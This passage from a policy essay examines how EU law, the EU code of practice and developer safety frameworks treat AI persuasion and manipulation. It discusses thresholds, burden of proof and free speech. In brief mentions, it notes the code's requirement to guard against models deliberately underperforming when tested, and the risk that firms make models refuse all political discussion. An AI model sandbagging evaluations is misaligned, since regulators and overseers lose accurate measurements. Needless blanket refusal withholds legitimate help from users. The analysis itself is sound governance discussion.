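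3. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.
4. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour through subliminal techniques. The European Parliament added the other techniques and the word "effect". A company therefore cannot use its good intentions as a defence if its software learned a manipulative tactic that nobody chose. The ban may not apply, however, if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

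The word "objective" seems to cover people who try to manipulate others and fail, but the harm condition limits the ban to attempts that might succeed. If a swindler builds a chatbot to frighten pensioners into handing over their savings and the first ten ignore it, the ban can still apply, because harm is reasonably likely if the eleventh might believe it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines require only that the effect be "likely" or "capable" of materialising. If the chatbot is so inept that it could never fool anyone, no harm is likely and the ban does not apply. The American policy on subliminal broadcasts covers both kinds of attempt.

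Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and under the guidelines, whether it is significant depends on how severe and reversible it is and how vulnerable the victims are. It is unclear whether deceiving voters counts as significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling people for political advertising could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. But the guidelines cover techniques that influence how people form opinions, and unlabelled deepfakes on matters of public interest could fall under the ban.

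The guidelines do not prohibit ordinary persuasion. A system may appeal to people's emotions if it is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information. The guidelines also allow false statements that a model produces by mistake, if the provider has warned users about them. That exception could matter a lot, since some of the most persuasive models in experiments also made many false claims.

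The guidelines say the ban protects people from becoming "mere tools for achieving certain ends". That reason would apply even if the manipulation failed or did no further damage, but the ban covers only manipulation that is likely to cause harm, a condition that comes from the danger rationale.

### The code of practice for advanced models

The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public safety, rights or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

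Every developer that signs the code must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the developer must define measurable levels based on what its models can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. The developer may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

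The code relies on the danger rationale. It also covers much that the ban in Article 5 does not, because a developer has to consider how others could misuse its model before anyone has done so. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to check compliance. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

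### Google DeepMind adds a threshold

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities covered by its safety policy. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and so can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

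If a model reached this level, Google would have to reduce the risk and make a written case that the model is safe before releasing it widely. Google would also protect the model against theft, but it argues that very costly security is not justified because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

Google calls the threshold exploratory and does not say how large a change in beliefs counts as substantial. A study could therefore find that a model shifts opinions by 12 points without establishing whether the model has reached the threshold. In 2026 Google introduced lower thresholds for "significant" harm, but it did not set one for manipulation.

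### OpenAI removes persuasion

OpenAI, by contrast, said in April 2025 that it would stop assessing its models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the harm it could do is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It planned instead to restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and to look for misuse after release.

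OpenAI applied the danger rationale with a very high bar for harm, and did not argue that its models were unpersuasive. A model that swung a national election might not meet that bar unless deaths or huge losses followed. A critical blog post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to deal with the milder forms of persuasion. But it objects that society could not cope with the most extreme level in OpenAI's previous framework, and that a company should track such risks long before they become serious. The objection is persuasive on testing. The finding that everyday covert persuasion has had little effect supports giving the risk a low priority for now, but we know this only because researchers measured it.

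OpenAI again addressed harmful manipulation in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU code and a Californian law. The framework sets three levels of risk each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It sets none for manipulation, saying that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the code, which requires measurable levels for all four risks, but the public document is a summary and the version given to regulators may say more.

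Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still listed the same three tracked categories, which do not include persuasion.

### Sorting the rules by reason

| Rule | What triggers it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique and likely significant harm | Danger and efficacy-independent |
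| The EU code | A risk of manipulation on a large scale | Danger |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | An ability to change beliefs and behaviour that could cause severe harm | Danger |
| OpenAI's limits on political campaigning | The type of use, however persuasive the model is | Danger or efficacy-independent |
| American law on deceptive advertising | A false or unsupported claim about the product | Claim testing |

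None of these rules depends on the invalidity rationale, probably because a persuasive chatbot that fails harms different people than a polygraph that fails. An honest worker may lose a job because of a faulty polygraph, whereas a chatbot that fails to persuade a voter harms the campaign that paid for it. A rule about advertising claims is usually enough to protect the campaign.

### A chatbot advertised at 12 points

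Suppose a company sells election campaigns a chatbot that it says raises support for a candidate by 12 percentage points. Independent researchers compare voters who talked to it with a control group, and might find that it raises support by 0, 3 or 12 points. Suppose also that lawmakers worried about danger have set a threshold of 5 points.

| Approach | Measured effect: 0 | Measured effect: 3 | Measured effect: 12 |
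|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidity rationale | Keep it off the market | Allow it only where a 3-point effect is good enough | Allow it |
| Danger rationale | Allow it, unless it will probably work soon | Allow it, but test new versions | Require strong safeguards or forbid it |
| Efficacy-independent rationale | Forbid it if it deceives voters or hides its purpose | The same | The same |
| Claim testing | Allow it, with no claim that it works | Allow it, advertised at 3 | Allow it, advertised at 12 |

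If the product has a 12-point effect, the invalidity rationale and claim testing leave the company free to sell it, even though this is when it affects voters most. The danger rationale doesn't stop the company from cheating its customers when the product has no effect. A legislature that wants to protect both voters and customers needs at least two rules.

No single row of this table would determine whether Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a chatbot. A chatbot that gained 12 points by openly presenting accurate evidence would count as lawful persuasion. A health chatbot that changed the behaviour of only 3% of its users could break the law if it deceived them about the risks of a medicine and some of them stopped taking it.

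A threshold based only on the size of the effect also ignores how many people the chatbot reaches. A chatbot with a 12-point effect and 10,000 users changes 1,200 minds on balance. One with a 3-point effect and a million users changes 30,000, but only the first exceeds the threshold. The code lists the number of users as a source of risk that developers should consider. A law with a fixed threshold could also account for the number of users by setting a lower threshold for widely used products.

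### When the result is close to the threshold

Now suppose that the researchers measure an effect of 6 points, plus or minus 2, so the true figure probably lies between 4 and 8. That result is too imprecise to prove that the effect is above 5 points or that it is below 5. The chatbot therefore stays on sale if the regulator has to prove that it exceeds 5 points, but comes off the market if the developer has to prove that it stays below 5.

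The result also depends on how much proof the law requires. If the margin of 2 points is the usual 95% margin, and there was no reason beforehand to expect a large or small effect, the probability that the true effect exceeds 5 points is about 84%. That is enough for a regulator who has to show only that the effect is more likely than not to exceed 5 points, but not for one who needs 95% certainty.

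Better measurement could settle many such cases, but it is expensive. If about half the voters support the candidate, a margin of error of 2 points on the difference between two groups requires roughly 4,800 people in each. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many, or about 19,200 per group. Whoever bears the burden of proof has a reason to pay for the larger study. If the regulator bears it, a developer whose chatbot is near the threshold benefits from leaving the evidence imprecise.

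An authority that wants to fine a company under Article 5(1)(a) has to show that every condition is met. The code puts the burden on the developer, who may proceed only after finding the risk acceptable. The developer's safety margin must allow for weak tests and later improvements in the model. In this example, a developer who allowed a 2-point margin would have to treat any measured effect above 3 as too high. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had, but this approach requires a threshold, and OpenAI has not published one for manipulation.

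Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense because they have the model, the data and usually the money. Harm may also be hard to reverse once many people have acted on bad advice. But a small company might not be able to afford a study of 38,000 people, and a mistaken ban would silence lawful speech. A reasonable compromise would be to require the developer to prove that the model is below the threshold to avoid monitoring and disclosure, but require the regulator to prove that it is above the threshold before banning it.

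### What sellers tell customers and regulators

A company in this position wants its customers to believe the figure is 12 points and its regulator to believe it is 3. It might be able to support both figures without lying, by taking the first from a trial with long conversations and carefully written instructions, and the second from a trial with short conversations and bland instructions. Cambridge Analytica had a similar incentive to boast to clients, and regulators later found its technology fairly ordinary.

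The EU code has rules meant to prevent weak testing. A developer must test its model with techniques at least as good as those available to people who would misuse it, and with the tools the model would have in normal use. It must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. Qualified outsiders must also run evaluations, and the developer may not retaliate against outside evaluators for publishing their findings.

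A developer can skip the required outside testing if the new model is no riskier than an earlier one that it has already judged acceptable. It can also skip the testing if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Few people have run large experiments on manipulation, so developers may use this second exception often.

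A regulator could make the two incentives work against each other by treating the advertisement as evidence. If the company advertised 12 points, the safety regulator would assume 12 until the company proved a lower figure, which would force it to correct the advertisement. The company could instead advertise "powerful conversations" with no number, but the rule would still discourage its most precise claims.

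This approach would work for firms that sell persuasion, but not for general chatbot developers. OpenAI and Google sell assistants, so they have little reason to advertise that these can change people's votes and mostly have reason to understate it. A campaign firm may also build its product on another company's model, so the regulator would need to see both the firm's claims and the developer's test results.

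Developers can also cite a rival's model to justify releasing their own. When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider that a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, since its own release then adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for one release, but if every company used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar provision for the risks it tracks, with stricter conditions. OpenAI must publicly announce any such change to its requirements, show that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

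Outside scrutiny of these judgements is limited. A member of the research organisation GovAI complains in a review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that the framework does not specify when outside experts would take part or what information they would receive. The framework also does not specify who can stop a release if Google's own teams disagree.

### Rules about tactics and rules about effects

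A rule can restrict what a model does, such as inventing a deadline to rush someone, or how much its behaviour changes people. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish "process harm", which manipulation always does because it undermines a person's reasoning, from "outcome harm", which occurs only if the manipulation works and leaves the person worse off. They argue that tests before release should cover both, because developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour at that stage but not yet its consequences in the world.

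A rule about tactics is easier to enforce than a rule about effects, because an inspector can read transcripts and look for threats or false urgency without recruiting thousands of volunteers to measure how the model influences people. But this inspection would miss a model that overwhelms people with more claims than they can check. A rule about effects would cover that model, but it would also cover one that persuades people by explaining the facts well.

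Article 5(1)(a) avoids both problems by requiring both a bad technique and likely harm, but this makes the ban narrow and violations difficult to prove. A legislature could instead treat the two separately. It could forbid clearly deceptive tactics whatever their effect, and use a large measured effect only as a reason to investigate how the model achieves it. The EU already has some rules closer to the first kind, such as the Digital Services Act's ban on online platforms designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users.

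Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, doubt that either kind of rule can do much for models with so many uses. They compare these models to a Swiss army knife, whose maker cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Detailed rules will not fit every use, and regulators will struggle to monitor performance across so many uses. They prefer to make companies study and manage their own risks, much as the EU code does. This is probably the best way to find unexpected kinds of manipulation. But it depends on the company's judgement, so the law still needs some fixed prohibitions that apply whatever the company concludes.

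### Keeping the rules up to date

Persuasion test results can go out of date quickly. An update like the one that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive would raise a chatbot from 3 points to 6.5, which is over the threshold, even if its name stayed the same.

A yearly test would often come too late. The code requires developers to review their policies at least every 12 months, and sooner if a model's capabilities change materially. Google DeepMind also checks new versions for large improvements. But developers decide for themselves what counts as a material change. Regulators could instead require a new test after any substantial change to a model's instructions or later training, as well as on a fixed date.

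Laws can also go out of date when the evidence behind them changes. Suppose legislators justify a ban on covert political chatbots only by saying that the chatbots shift votes by 12 points. If a better study then finds 2 points, companies will ask for repeal. The ban would be safer if legislators had also stated that voters are entitled to know when someone has paid a chatbot to persuade them. German judges kept polygraph results out of court in 1998 by changing their reason for excluding them, but legislators can state several reasons from the start.

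Adding reasons for a rule strengthens it only if each could support the rule alone. If a campaign chatbot turned out to have no effect on voters, the objections that it shifts votes and threatens democracy would both lose force, though the objection that it hides its purpose would still stand. Different reasons may also support different rules. If the chatbot doesn't work, the complaint that it cheats campaigns justifies refunds for them, but not a ban on letting it talk to voters. Legislators should therefore attach each reason to its own provision, so that new evidence can change one part of the law without undermining the rest.

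Review clauses can follow the same division. A rule against hidden sponsors needs no review when models become more persuasive, but a 5-point threshold does. The law could say in advance what evidence would change the threshold, such as two large field studies that found smaller or larger effects than expected. Legislators also have to choose between a review, which leaves the rule in force unless they vote to change it, and an expiry date, which ends the rule unless they vote to keep it. An expiry date suits a rule based on an uncertain forecast, but it is risky for the rest of the law because an industry that has grown in the meantime could end those rules just by preventing a vote.

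### Is persuasion free speech?

Persuading people is one of the main purposes of free speech, and a limit on how much a model can change people's views would punish speakers for being convincing. It could also restrict the wrong models, since a 5-point limit might block an informative model and allow a vague one. The people who build a model and the people who want to hear its arguments have speech rights, even if the model has none.

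This objection is strong against a ban based only on effects but much weaker against rules on deception, because a listener cannot judge an argument properly if the speaker has lied about the facts or hidden who is paying. A law could require a campaign's chatbot to identify its sponsor and its goal, and otherwise leave it free to argue. False claims would still persuade some people who had no time to check them, but those people would at least know to be suspicious.

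The boundary will still be uncertain. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the guidelines' test for influence on people's values and opinions highly subjective. Companies that fear large fines may make their models refuse to discuss politics at all. The harm condition in Article 5(1)(a) weakens the ban's protection against manipulation, but it also reduces this risk, since a heated argument about taxes is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm.

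### Would limits on manipulation block good uses?

A chatbot that persuaded an extra 12% of smokers to quit would save many lives, but it would rely on much the same abilities as one that sold them worthless supplements. If developers had to make their models less persuasive in general, the models would also help fewer smokers quit.

Most current rules do not require developers to make models less persuasive. OpenAI's framework notes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, and Google DeepMind's safeguards include monitoring, checking who users are, and training models to refuse harmful requests. A developer can let a model use accurate evidence to argue for quitting smoking and still stop it from impersonating a doctor to sell pills. These safeguards will sometimes fail, so a threshold that triggers extra protection is still useful for very persuasive models.

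The harder case is a chatbot that exaggerates the dangers of smoking and gets more people to quit than an honest one would. Article 5(1)(a) would probably allow it, because quitting does not significantly harm the smoker. It would still be manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, and the smoker would have reason to distrust the chatbot's later medical advice. A developer who wants to use such methods should first have to show that they help more people quit than honest persuasion does, and should then use them only on smokers who have agreed to it.
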